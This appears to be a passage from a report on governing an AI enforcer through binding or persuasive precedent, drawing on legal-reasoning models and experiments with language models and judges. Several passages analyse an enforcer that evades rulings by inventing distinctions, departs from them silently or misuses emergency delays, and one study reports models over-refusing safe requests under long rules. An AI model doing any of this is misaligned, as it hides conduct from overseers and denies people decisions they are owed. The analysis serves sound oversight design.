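The program also tolerates errors in its training data. When Alcaraz and colleagues gave each training case a 40 per cent chance of having its answer replaced at random, accuracy on new cases stayed above 90 per cent. This tolerance is useful when the wrong answers are accidents, but it is a serious defect if every answer is a binding ruling, because an unusual ruling that the enforcer must follow can have as little effect as a mistake. Learned weights therefore suit persuasive guidance better. They could show the overseers which outcome their past rulings tend to support before they decide the teacher's case.

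### Why similar text is a poor test

Many AI systems find past cases by text embedding. A model turns each document into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for documents about similar things, and the system retrieves the past cases whose lists are closest to the new case's. This method is easy to set up because it needs no agreed factors, but the closeness of two cases doesn't show whether the ruling in one covers the other.

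We can see the problem by measuring similarity as the number of factors two cases share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The table compares five new cases with the woman's, including a nurse's, which has every factor in the woman's case plus *d3*, and a cook's, which has only *l1* and *d1*.

| Member | Factors | Similarity to the woman's case | Reason model |
|---|---|---|---|
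| Nurse | *l1*, *l2*, *d1*, *d2*, *d3* | 0.80 | Open |
| Carpenter | *l1*, *l2*, *d1* | 0.75 | Must release |
| Baker | *l1*, *d1*, *d2* | 0.75 | Must release |
| Teacher | *l1*, *d1*, *d2*, *d3* | 0.60 | Open |
| Cook | *l1*, *d1* | 0.50 | Must release |

The ruling requires the cook's release even though his case is the least similar to the woman's, and it doesn't settle the nurse's case, which is the most similar. So no similarity cut-off can determine which cases the ruling covers, because the measure ignores which side a difference helps. The cook lacks some of the facts that counted against the woman, so his case for release is stronger than hers was, while the nurse has one extra fact that counts against her.

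Precedent, unlike similarity, also depends on which case came first. The ruling in the woman's case settles the carpenter's, but if the carpenter had come first, a ruling in her favor would not have settled the woman's case, because *d2* would have been new.

Embeddings are more sophisticated than this measure, but they reflect everything in a file, including the member's trade and the writer's style. A file in which the community disclosed the debt may have an embedding very close to that of a file in which it did not, since the two can differ by a single word. The search can also miss a binding ruling, which then has no effect on the enforcer's decision.

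Once people have recorded the factors in each ruling, the enforcer can check every ruling instead of searching for relevant ones. Embeddings remain useful for finding any persuasive guidance that might be relevant, and for finding past files that help the enforcer recognise a factor in a new file.

The factor test can also go wrong, because someone has to read the file and decide which factors are present. If a language model judges each of the five factors correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 77 per cent of the time. A single error can reverse the answer, for instance if the model overlooks *l1* in the baker's file. The enforcer should therefore show each member the factors it has listed for her case and let her correct them.

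Developers can also use the models to test an enforcer that reads files directly. A classifier assigns an outcome to each set of facts. Liu and colleagues show that a set of rulings is consistent exactly when some classifier can reproduce them all and, whenever it decides a case for one side, also decides every stronger case for that side. To check whether an enforcer meets the second condition, testers could remove *d2* from the woman's file and see whether the enforcer still releases her. They can try all 32 combinations of five factors, but with 26 factors they would have to sample.

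### Who chooses the factors

The list of factors affects the results as much as the ranking does. When Alcaraz and colleagues gave every consideration the same weight, and so used no information from decided cases, their program still chose correctly in 62 to 73 per cent of cases. Most of the program's accuracy came from the description of which facts counted for and against each action. The researchers suggest that domain experts, such as professional ethicists, could write these descriptions.

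Under a charter, the overseers should approve the list after hearing from members and communities, because an expert could easily leave out a fact that matters to the people in those communities. If the enforcer wrote the list, it could omit *l1*, and the woman's best argument would be missing from every file.

Whether an earlier ruling covers a new case also depends on how generally the facts are described. Canavotto and Horty (2023), in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, give the example of two parents, Jack and Jo, who decide when their children may have ice cream. Emma folded her clothes but threw toys on the floor, and at school she handed in her homework but didn't pay attention. Jo lets her have ice cream because she finds that Emma tidied her room and so behaved at home, and that this outweighs her misbehaviour at school. Then Max, who made his bed but interrupted his teacher,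 asks Jack for ice cream. The two children have no basic facts in common, so if the record contains only such facts, Jack is free to refuse. But Max also behaved at home and misbehaved at school, so if Jo's ruling applies at that more general level, Jack has to say yes.

A record of bare facts can also bind too broadly. Suppose Jo had found that Emma behaved well at school on the whole, because her homework made up for her inattention. On the bare record, folded clothes would outweigh inattention. A child who folded his clothes, paid no attention and had no homework to hand in would be entitled to ice cream, even though Jo never decided whether good behaviour at home outweighs bad behaviour at school.

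Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist, objects that such intermediate factors are not part of the law. He thinks the engineers who build the models invent these factors to describe how judges reason, and that judges might not recognise them. Canavotto and Horty accept that he may be right about trade secrets, but they want their models to apply beyond law, including to the ethics of AI.

Overseers can avoid his objection by adopting the intermediate factors in their own ruling. If they wrote that the woman may leave because her community treated her unfairly, in this case by hiding the debt, their ruling could also protect a member whose community doubled the price halfway through her course. The enforcer should not make that connection on its own, because it could then extend a ruling without limit.

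Both models also treat a factor as either present or absent. The hardship factor, *l2*, therefore covers both a longer walk to work and a violent household. Canavotto cites work on factors with several values, which would let overseers distinguish the two, but the enforcer would then have to judge the degree of hardship.

### How free distinguishing empties a ruling

Under both models, one new factor favoring the side that lost the earlier case is enough to take a new case outside that ruling. This makes sense for the teacher, whose pupils would lose their lessons. But every case differs in some detail, and an AI enforcer can search a file for differences without tiring. If it may add factors to the list, it can hold the baker because he is the only one in his community who can repair the oven, and the next member because she would leave just before the harvest. It could go on like this without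 ever contradicting the woman's ruling or having to apply it.

A longer list means each ruling settles fewer cases, even if the enforcer is honest. Suppose a member's case matches the woman's, but the list also contains repayment factors that were absent from hers, each of which appears independently in one case out of ten. The ruling settles 59 per cent of matching cases if there are 5 such factors, 12 per cent if there are 20, and about 0.5 per cent if there are 50.

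If the enforcer can decide at will that a binding ruling does not cover a new case, the ruling constrains it less than persuasive guidance would. The enforcer has to log any disagreement with guidance, but it can avoid applying a binding ruling in this way and still appear to obey it.

The charter should therefore let the enforcer apply factors that the overseers have already approved, but not add new ones. The enforcer can then recognise by itself that *d3* puts the teacher's case outside the ruling. If it thinks an unlisted fact should matter, it has to propose that fact to the overseers, and it should follow the earlier ruling until they answer. The baker would then leave on the day he asked, and the overseers could decide later whether being the only person who can repair an oven should count against anyone.

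A closed list of factors is dangerous when it omits an urgent fact. If a member has a deadly infection and the list doesn't include infection, the woman's ruling would require the enforcer to let him travel to the next community that afternoon. Binding rulings therefore need to allow the same short delay to prevent irreversible harm as persuasive guidance does. The charter should also require the enforcer to report every delay, because it could use emergencies to avoid following a ruling.

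## Experiments on binding and non-binding precedent

A closed list of factors determines when an AI enforcer must follow an earlier ruling. A designer also needs to know how people and language models treat past decisions in practice, and whether they decide better when those decisions bind them.

### When chosen precedents fix the outcome

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) tested the choice between binding and non-binding precedent most directly. They asked 35 people from three Reddit communities to judge whether comments should stay up. Another 60 people rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. All 60 had seen toxic posts online, and they were grouped by whether they had also been the target of such posts.

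Some participants worked from written rules, either their community's published guidelines or a list of signs of toxicity. The others worked from past decisions, in three steps:

1. Software retrieved the 15 past cases whose text was most similar to the new one.
2. The participant marked each of them as a precedent or as not applicable.
3. The most common decision among the marked precedents became the decision in the new case. The most similar precedent broke any tie.

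For the non-binding version, participants who used past cases also gave their own final answer, which could contradict the precedents they had just marked. Chen and Zhang counted a decision as accurate if it matched the Reddit moderators' actual decision on the comment, or the average rating from people in the same group. The table gives the gain in accuracy over written rules, in percentage points.

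| Group | People, binding | People, non-binding | Language model, binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games community | 16.0 | Not significant | 32.9 |
| Coronavirus community | 23.3 | Not significant | 23.9 |
| "Am I the Asshole" community | 3.3 (not significant) | 20.0 | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Had seen toxic posts | 16.7 | Not significant | 23.6 |
| Had also been targets | 19.1 | Not significant | 20.8 |

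In four of the five groups, people did better than the written rules only when the majority of their chosen precedents decided the outcome. The binding and non-binding versions used the same people, cases and marked precedents, so their results could differ only where someone decided against that majority. In those four groups, such departures seem to have made the decisions worse. Persuasive guidance may therefore achieve little if deciders have to consider past rulings but then trust their own impressions.

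In the fifth group, by contrast, only the non-binding version gave a significant gain. This group, "Am I the Asshole", is a community where people ask who was at fault in a quarrel. Chen and Zhang suspect that its moderators' tolerance of doubtful posts makes precedents less useful, but they lacked the data to check. They compared each version only with the written rules, not with the other version, so the apparent advantage of binding precedents over non-binding ones could be partly due to chance.

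The human samples were small. The Coronavirus result rests on ten comments and about three people per method. The lowest p-value among the human results (the probability of a difference at least this large if the method had no effect) was 0.010, and a simple correction for testing five groups would require a value below 0.01. The language model's four gains remain significant after Holm's correction, a standard adjustment for multiple tests.

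The rules may also have been at a disadvantage, because both toxicity groups received the same list of signs while the precedents included each group's own ratings. Some of the gain from precedents could therefore come from information that better rules might have supplied.

Precedent was also less binding in this experiment than it would be under a charter, because participants could discard any past case without giving a reason, and only the cases they kept determined the result. An AI enforcer with the same freedom could avoid any ruling it disliked. The method also assumed that past decisions were correct. Its accuracy scores measure how well precedents predict the same moderators' decisions, so consistently unfair moderators would have produced equally good scores.

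The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, judged the relevance of each past case separately, and a formula then produced the decision. The 15 cases would not all fit into one prompt, so Chen and Zhang never tested how the model would treat precedents it was free to ignore.

Retrieving only one or three cases was risky because accuracy was unpredictable, and in the Games community accuracy was still improving at ten cases. An enforcer that searches for guidance should therefore read several rulings rather than rely only on the closest one.

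### A model that may ignore past decisions

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran much of the missing test in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. They gave newer models a written policy, a request for a refund or other payment, and three past cases. They told the models to decide by applying the policy to the facts, and did not say that past decisions had any force. They chose requests that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes refused when it saw no past cases.

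In one example, a customer asked the online game shop Steam to refund a game she had bought nine days earlier and played for three hours. An update had then removed the online mode the shop had advertised. The policy guaranteed refunds only for less than two hours of play and left other requests to the shop's discretion. The researchers showed the model three similar requests with weaker grounds for a refund, including one from a customer who had played for 120 hours. When the shop was recorded as having refused all three, the model never approved the new request in six attempts. When the researchers changed only the recorded decisions to approvals, it approved the request all six times.

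Across 65 requests under paraphrased versions of nine real policies, the same change raised approvals by 41.7 percentage points for DeepSeek and 32.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Under invented policies, the increases were 53.7 points for DeepSeek, 31.2 for Luna and 30.9 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Without any past cases, Luna had decided 45 of the 65 requests the same way all six times, and even on those its approvals moved by 27 points.

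Guidance can have much of the effect of a binding precedent without being binding. In the Steam example, it did so even though the writer of the past cases thought the policy called for refusing all three. A case-only ruling left in an AI enforcer's files would probably influence the enforcer in the same way.

The models followed some past decisions more than others. In a separate run with DeepSeek, decisions in near-copies of the same request moved approvals by 43 points, while decisions in near-copies of a different request under the same policy moved them by only 9. Close resemblance therefore strongly affected the model's decisions, even though it is a poor test of whether a ruling applies.

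The facts of past cases had the opposite effect from their outcomes. When Yao and colleagues removed the recorded decisions, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26.2 points lower when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved refusal. This may be because a request looks weaker beside stronger ones. The effect was about the same size whether human annotators thought the new request deserved approval or refusal, so the model was not simply correcting its mistakes.

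This complicates the plan to keep case-only rulings out of later decisions by hiding their outcomes. If the index of past referrals describes the woman's hardship, a man with less hardship may look undeserving by comparison, even though the enforcer cannot see that she left. The index should list only the legal question and leave out the facts.

Neither study told a model what force its past decisions had. A designer could test the effect of doing so by giving the enforcer the same requests three times, saying first that the earlier ruling binds, then that it guides, and then that it has no force. Half of the earlier rulings should be sound and half plainly mistaken. If the instructions work, the enforcer will follow both kinds when they bind, follow the sound ones much more often than the mistaken ones when they guide, and decide as if it had seen no ruling when they have no force.

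### Judges, students and GPT

Experienced judges may be less responsive to precedent than these models. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case from an international tribunal. The researchers varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more.

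The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's personal characteristics.

The experiment does not show that judges ignore binding precedent. The precedent was deliberately weak, and none of these judges worked under the tribunal. With about 15 judges on each side of the comparison, even a gap of 30 percentage points could be due to chance, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The written reasons are more troubling for a charter that relies on logs, because a reviewer who read only the reasons would have thought the law decided the appeal.

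Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared the 31 judges with 91 students from elite US law schools. Unlike the judges' decisions, the students' decisions followed the precedent and showed no strong association with sympathy for the defendant.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. As with the students, precedent strongly affected its decisions but sympathy did not. They tried rewording the prompt in several ways to make the model decide more like a human judge, but none worked.

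Their later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, tested GPT-5, a 2025 model, against 61 federal judges on a different problem, in which a passenger sues the friend who was driving him when they had an accident and the court must choose which jurisdiction's law applies. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the researchers varied the location of the accident, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law set a firm rule or a flexible standard. GPT-5 was right every time. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors.

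A perfect score is most informative when the law is a firm rule. Under a flexible standard, a judge has to weigh the circumstances, so one who departs from the expected answer may be using discretion the law gives her. The study also tested how GPT-5 applied stated law, which is easier than working out what an earlier ruling covers.

Posner and Saran regard the judges' departures as a strength because a judge can refuse to apply a rule that would have bad results. With some amusement, the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes their argument that GPT must be the worse judge because it decides like a student. Posner made the same point in an April 2026 lecture, asking, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

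That argument assumes that the judges departed from the law for good reasons. In the war crimes appeal, they were swayed by a feature that the law treats as irrelevant. A judge who helps a defendant because she likes him is not correcting a bad rule, and she may be harsh to the next defendant if she dislikes him. The experiments measured how closely each group followed the law, not whether departing from it led to better outcomes, so they can't show whether the judges or GPT had better judgment.

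GPT-4o's behaviour is encouraging for a charter that makes rulings binding, but a charter that makes them only persuasive needs an enforcer that also recognises when a ruling would do harm.

### Whether models agree on what a clause means

GPT-5 was consistent on the car accident, but other models may disagree with it on some questions. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable opportunity arises and the other side can receive full compensation, and collected 158,388 pieces of advice. In the basic version, GPT-5 always recommended breaking the contract. Claude Opus 4.1, also from 2025, recommended it 3.9 per cent of the time.

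If developers replaced one of these models with the other, an unwritten practice of releasing members who want to leave before repaying their training could suddenly end. Such a large difference between the models strengthens the argument for written rulings. However, the Vanderbilt question asked for advice, and the two models might have agreed more closely if asked what a contract required.

A model that gives a stable answer may still be wrong about how clear the clause is. In one example from *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), a household bans shoes to keep its floor clean, and a visitor arrives in brand new ones, which break the wording of the rule without defeating its purpose. People take both wording and purpose into account and differ among themselves. Among models available by early 2025, repeated answers from one model varied less than the answers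 of a comparable group of people. So even if an AI enforcer gives the same answer a hundred times, a hundred members might not all read the charter that way, and the enforcer may still have a gap case to refer.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes two remedies for models that interpret the same principle differently. One is to keep revising an ambiguous rule until interpretations of it differ less. The other is to instruct the model to follow limits on interpretation, much as courts follow conventions for reading statutes. Under a charter, revisions that changed the text would need the assembly's approval. Interpretive conventions could go straight into the enforcer's instructions, provided the overseers wrote them.

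### Short principles with example cases

Examples can also help a model apply a principle without binding it to anything. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of telling a model which requests to refuse. One was a long list of detailed safety rules, and the other was a short principle, such as respecting social norms and the law, with a few example cases.

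The experiments covered three open models: the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA 3 (2024), and Deepthought-8B, a small model that writes out its reasoning. The table shows how much each model helped with plainly harmful requests. Lower scores are better.

| Model | No added instructions | Long rules | Short principle and cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3, 8 billion | 0.64 | 2.28 | 0.00 |
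| LLaMA 3, 70 billion | 1.20 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Deepthought-8B | 7.02 | 1.20 | 0.24 |

The long rules made the smaller LLaMA model slightly worse. They also made all three models less helpful with safe requests. A manager who asks how to eliminate jobs at her company, for instance, may get a refusal because the model reacts to the word "eliminate". When the researchers trained the two smaller models on about 500 worked examples, reasoning from cases again beat reasoning from the long rules at both refusing harmful requests and answering safe ones.

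The LLaMA models were already close to zero, so most of their improvements were tiny. The version with cases also had shorter rules, so some of the benefit may have come from removing the long list. A short principle without cases might have done nearly as well.

Researchers or models wrote the cases as illustrations. No overseer had decided them, and no one's freedom depended on whether a model treated two of them alike. The results support giving an enforcer a few examples with each broad clause, but they don't show whether the enforcer would obey a ruling it disagreed with. Larger models might handle long rules better than these did.

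### Finding the difference that matters

An enforcer that obeys rulings must also recognise when one doesn't apply. Zhang, Gray and colleagues tested this in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) with the factors that CATO uses for trade secret disputes. They generated 253 pairs of four-factor cases for each of three tasks, and a program worked out the correct answers from formal rules.

In the first task, each model had to list every difference that weakened the comparison with the earlier case. All the models scored 100 per cent. They included GPT-5, two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3, all from 2025.

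In the second task, models had to judge whether a lawyer could emphasise a given difference or play it down, using a chart that linked factors to broader legal concerns. For example, a lawyer could play down a company's lack of a security measure that an earlier winner had if the company had taken another that served the same purpose. GPT-5 was right in 92 per cent of cases, and the weakest reasoning model in 65 per cent. The third task was to find every difference that a lawyer could emphasise but not play down. The reasoning models got the full list right in only 11 to 34 per cent of cases, and a version of Qwen3 without extended reasoning never did.

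These results support a strict test for distinguishing cases. Under Horty's result model, an earlier ruling binds exactly when there are no differences of the kind models identified in the first task. Models could therefore apply the test reliably once people had listed the factors, and so could an ordinary program. If the charter instead let the enforcer decide which differences are significant, the enforcer would need the skill these models lacked.

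The low scores overstate the weakness somewhat, because a model that missed one of several differences got no credit. Newer models may also do much better. But the files were easier than real ones, since the researchers supplied the factors.

In an incidental finding, GPT-5 wrote about 45 per cent more reasoning on the second task when it was wrong than when it was right. Unusually long reasoning might therefore signal difficulty and help an enforcer decide when to refer a case. The enforcer would need other triggers, because a quick answer can also be wrong.

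### Recognising a ruling that no longer binds

If overseers overrule a decision, the enforcer has to stop applying it. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models the full text of US Supreme Court decisions that expressly overruled earlier ones, and asked which cases had been overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named all the overruled cases in 73 per cent of the 236 examples, and GPT-5 in 71 per cent. Some errors were partial, such as naming one overruled case but missing another. In others, the model picked a case that the Court had only mentioned, or invented one.

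The researchers also named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier. The correct answer was always yes. GPT-5 wrongly answered no in 55 of the 236 examples, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it did not know in 131. Gemini's answer would be safer for an AI enforcer, which could then refer the question to its overseers. GPT-5's mistake could leave a community member subject to a rule that the overseers had already abandoned.

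These decisions had a median length of 17,607 words, and some dated from the nineteenth century. GPT-5 identified the overruled cases 82 per cent of the time in decisions since 1954, but only 35 per cent in those before 1882. Short, modern rulings from overseers would make the task easier.

Courts also weaken rulings in less obvious ways. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, asked models to classify 239 references to earlier cases, using only the relevant paragraphs. With five broad categories, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 79.1 per cent of the time, but a model that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have been right about 65 per cent of the time. With more specific labels, GPT-5-mini did best, at 67.7 per cent. Gemini also missed 30 per cent of the references that showed the earlier case was no longer valid.

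This weakness affects real systems. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a search tool for public defenders. Its designers decided not to search all case law, partly because the tool might return decisions that no longer stood, and they call automatic detection of overturned cases an unresolved problem. Instead, the tool searches past briefs and internal documents that carry warnings about such cases.

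A charter can avoid most of this difficulty. Judges often leave lawyers to work out how much of an old case survives, but overseers can keep a single register of which rulings are in force and which have lapsed. Developers should check that the enforcer looks up a ruling's status there before applying it. *NitiBench+* (2026), which tests 33 models on Thai legal questions, found that searching the law now in force recovered some of the marks that models lost on amended and repealed statutes, but only some models used the search tool.

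## The cost of a wrong ruling and ways to correct it

A register lists the rulings in force for the AI enforcer, but some of them will be wrong. The harm from a wrong ruling depends on how many members it affects before the overseers withdraw it, and that number differs greatly among the three designs.

### One large mistake or fifty small ones

A small model with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose that *N* = 1,000 members with identical training debts ask to leave, and that the overseers get the question wrong with probability *e* = 5 per cent each time they answer it.

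Under case-only rulings, the overseers answer 1,000 times. If their errors are independent, they can expect *Ne* = 50 wrong decisions. The standard deviation, or typical distance from that average, is √(*Ne*(1 − *e*)), which is about 7, so the total will usually be between 36 and 64.

Under binding precedent, the overseers answer once and the enforcer applies their answer to everyone. The expected number of wrong decisions is again 50, but there is a 95 per cent chance of none and a 5 per cent chance of 1,000. The standard deviation is *N*√(*e*(1 − *e*)), or about 218.

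Neither design is better on average. Binding precedent saves 999 referrals and treats identical members identically, whereas case-only rulings might hold 50 people and let 950 others with the same debt leave. But case-only rulings make a disaster almost impossible, which matters to communities that pool money to compensate members for mistakes, because they could probably pay 60 members but might go bankrupt paying 1,000.

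### What correction adds

Now suppose that each wrong decision has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the error, perhaps because the member complains and the overseers realise they misread the charter. They then replace the ruling with a correct one. On average, a wrong ruling will cause about 100 wrong decisions before the overseers replace it (1 ÷ 0.01). Since the first ruling is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, the expected number of wrong decisions falls from 50 to about 5.

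| Design | Referrals | Expected wrong decisions | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-only rulings | 1,000 | 50 | 7 |
| Binding ruling, never corrected | 1 | 50 | 218 |
| Binding ruling, corrected once exposed | 1, or 2 if the first is wrong | 5 | 31 |

Under case-only rulings, the same complaints would reduce the total only from 50 to 49.5, because each successful one corrects a single member's case.

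The advantage of binding precedent therefore depends on wrong decisions being discovered. If each wrong decision has a 0.1 per cent chance of being discovered, a wrong ruling causes about 632 wrong decisions and the expected total rises to 32. Members who are wrongly held may be too frightened to complain, while a community that wrongly loses a trained member has the money and motive to do so. Rulings that are too harsh on members could therefore easily outlast those that are too lenient.

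The model also assumes that the overseers deal with each complaint before the enforcer decides the next case. If the enforcer decides 200 cases in an afternoon and the overseers hear complaints in the evening, a wrong ruling causes about 231 wrong decisions instead of 100. A charter could make the enforcer apply a new ruling gradually when the ruling allows it to hold people. This would make less sense for a ruling that requires it to release people, since every day of delay would keep someone detained.

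Overseers can also mistakenly replace a right ruling with a wrong one. If each correct decision had a 1-in-1,900 chance of leading them to do so, that would cancel the whole benefit of correction and bring the expected total back to 50.

### When guidance does better

Under persuasive guidance, the enforcer's own judgement comes in. Suppose it departs from a wrong ruling with probability *q* in each case and from a right one with probability *r*, and that the question has only two possible answers, so that departing from a wrong ruling gives the right result. Without correction, the expected number of wrong decisions is *N*[*e*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *e*)*r*]. Guidance therefore does better than a binding ruling when

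*e* × *q* > (1 − *e*) × *r*.

The left side is the share of cases that the enforcer rescues, and the right side is the share that it spoils.

An enforcer that departs from 60 per cent of wrong rulings and 2 per cent of right ones rescues 3 per cent of cases and spoils 1.9 per cent. Its expected total is 39, below the 50 expected from always obeying. If it departs from 5 per cent of right rulings instead, it spoils 4.75 per cent of cases and the total rises to about 68, which is worse than always obeying.

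If *e* is 5 per cent, the enforcer has to be more than 19 times as likely to depart from a wrong ruling as from a right one. If the overseers were wrong 20 per cent of the time, it would have to be more than four times as likely. Guidance therefore requires an enforcer with good judgement or overseers with poor judgement, and a designer who expects the overseers to have poor judgement should probably choose different ones. Most of the groups in Chen and Zhang's experiment seem not to have met the required ratio.

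The case for persuasive guidance is even weaker when overseers can correct wrong rulings. Suppose the better of the two enforcers departs from rulings without telling anyone. It spares 60 per cent of the members whom a wrong ruling would have harmed, who then have no reason to complain. With fewer complaints, the ruling stays in force about two and a half times as long and still causes nearly 100 wrong decisions. The enforcer also keeps departing from right rulings, so the expected total is about 25 wrong decisions, compared with 5 for a binding ruling that the overseers can correct.

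An enforcer that follows a wrong ruling while reporting its objection to the overseers could get the ruling corrected within a few cases. However, it might never object, because an enforcer that misses a mistake in one case will probably miss it in the next identical one.

### What these numbers leave out

The 1,000 case-only rulings are unlikely to be independent if the same five overseers make them all. If the errors in any two cases have a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation rises from 7 to 69. If the panel has a fixed prejudice, its case-only rulings would be nearly as risky as one binding ruling, and would take 1,000 referrals instead of one.

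Real cases are also never identical. Suppose one member in ten has an unusual circumstance that makes the opposite answer correct, but the binding ruling covers them anyway. Even a correct ruling then produces 100 wrong decisions, and the expected total without correction is 140, while case-only rulings would still produce 50. Only a narrower ruling or a power to distinguish will remove those 100 errors, because they occur even when the ruling is correct. Clark (2015), in *Scope and precedent*, models the same choice for the US Supreme Court, which can write a precise rule that controls few cases or a looser one that covers more cases with less certain results.

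The model gives every wrong decision the same weight, although some cause irreversible harm. It also assigns no loss to replacing a ruling, although members who relied on the old one may end up worse off.

### Courts that learn from their cases

Published models of precedent assume a court that learns, rather than a fixed error rate. *A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2010) models a court looking for an unknown threshold that separates acceptable conduct below it from unacceptable conduct above it. Investigating a case costs *C* and always reveals the right answer. Relying on precedent costs nothing, but a wrong decision costs *L*.

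Suppose the question is how many days' notice, from 0 to 100, a community may demand from a departing member. The overseers have investigated two demands. They allowed 20 days and rejected 80, which leaves everything in between undecided.

Baker and Mezzetti prove that the court should never investigate all the open cases, however few resources an investigation takes. A demand for 21 days is so close to 20 that checking it would almost certainly confirm the earlier answer. The court should investigate only demands in an inner range, say 40 to 60 days. Based on the two precedents, it allows anything below 40 and rejects anything above 60.

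Whether the court ever finds the exact threshold depends on its costs. If *C* is at most half of *L*, it keeps learning until it knows. If *C* is higher, it stops once the open range has shrunk to this fraction of the scale or less:

4(1 − *δ*)(2*C* − *L*) ÷ (*δL*)

Here *δ* is the weight the court gives to the next period relative to the present one, and the formula assumes that every notice period is equally likely to come up and equally likely to be the threshold. If *δ* is 0.9 and an investigation costs 60 per cent as much as a wrong decision, the court stops investigating when the unsettled range is about 9 days or less. If an investigation costs as much as a wrong decision, it stops at about 44 days. It then draws a line in the middle of the unsettled range and leaves it there, knowing it is probably in the wrong place. Overseers who need thirty hours for a binding ruling might reasonably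 do the same.

In the model, a careful court may also treat like cases differently. Suppose one community demands 62 days' notice, and the court rejects the demand without investigating because it is above 60. The next community demands 58 days. The court investigates and finds this acceptable. The open range is now 58 to 80 days, and the court investigates only demands between 64 and 74. A third community that demands 62 days will now succeed, although the first one failed. Baker and Mezzetti conclude that some unequal treatment is worth accepting for the sake of better rules. *A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence* (2012), the published version, adds in its abstract that such inconsistencies become less likely as the court learns.

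Baker and Mezzetti think their results also apply to an employee who decides which grievances to send to a superior, which is close to an AI enforcer's task. They conjecture, without modelling it, that a court relying on precedent should lean against a side that can bring cases more easily than the other. Under a charter, that side would often be the enforcer.

In their model, the court never errs when it investigates, so the model leaves out rulings that were wrong from the start. Every mistake comes from applying a ruling to a case that doesn't quite fit, a problem missing from the scenario with 1,000 identical members.

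Callander and Clark (2017), in *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World*, drop the single threshold. In their model, a higher court can see the right answer in any case it hears, at a cost, and lower courts can only reason from its rulings. They represent the law as a Brownian motion, a random path that tends to fall as the facts become less acceptable but sometimes rises along the way. A case is acceptable where the path is above zero.

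For a case between two rulings, the lower court estimates the path's height by drawing a straight line between them. Suppose the height is 3 at 20 days' notice, which is clearly acceptable, and −1 at 80 days, which is slightly too long. The line crosses zero at 65 days, so the lower court allows demands for up to 65 days' notice and rejects longer ones. It is least sure of the right decision at 65 days, but least sure of the path's height at 50 days, halfway between the rulings, where a mistake could be larger.

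Callander and Clark prove that among the cases between two such rulings, the higher court does best to hear one strictly between these two points, here between 50 and 65 days. An enforcer that refers only the cases it is least sure about would send demands of about 65 days. The overseers would learn more if they could choose some cases themselves.

In this model the rules can gain exceptions over time but never lose any. The higher court is certain to stop hearing cases eventually, while most of the path is still unknown. Once it decides that the next case isn't worth hearing, it learns nothing new that would give it a reason to start again. It also has no reason to reverse itself, because it always sees the right answer. Callander and Clark suggest that this would change if the court had given tentative advice about unexplored cases, or if something like the mobile phone raised questions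 that the court had not anticipated in its older rulings.

*Learning While Setting Precedents* (Chen and Eraslan, 2020) allows for wrong rulings and compares binding with non-binding precedent. In its model, a decision-maker can investigate to learn the right threshold or rule without checking. Under binding precedent, she has to follow an earlier ruling even after she discovers that it was wrong. She therefore investigates more in early cases than she would under non-binding precedent, but less in later ones, because she may not be able to use what she learns. When investigation takes little effort relative to the importance of the rulings, the early care outweighs the lasting mistakes, and binding precedent gives better rulings overall. When investigation takes a lot of effort, binding precedent gives worse rulings.

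Overseers who can always fix a ruling later may take less care over it now, which is a real objection to making correction easy. In the model of the 1,000 debtors, with a 1 per cent chance of exposure, their error rate would have to rise from 5 to 50 per cent to cancel the benefit and return the expected total to 50. With a 0.1 per cent chance, a rise to about 8 per cent would be enough. A charter therefore shouldn't rely on later correction where mistakes seldom come to light.

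### Who may overrule, and on what grounds

For most of the twentieth century, Britain's highest court could not overrule its own decisions. The judges thought it better to tolerate an occasional hardship than to let people reargue every question. *Departing from Precedent* (Reed, 2023), a lecture by the president of the UK Supreme Court, describes the result as "judicial gymnastics". Judges relied on thin differences between cases to avoid precedents they disliked, which itself made the law less certain. Overseers who could never overrule a ruling would be tempted to do the same.

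The rule changed on 26 July 1966, when the Lord Chancellor, Gardiner (1966), told the House of Lords in a Practice Statement that following precedent too rigidly could cause injustice and hold back the development of the law. The Law Lords, who then formed the highest court, would still treat their past decisions as normally binding but would depart from one "when it appears right to do so". They would consider the danger of upsetting existing contracts, property settlements and tax arrangements, and the special need for certainty in criminal law.

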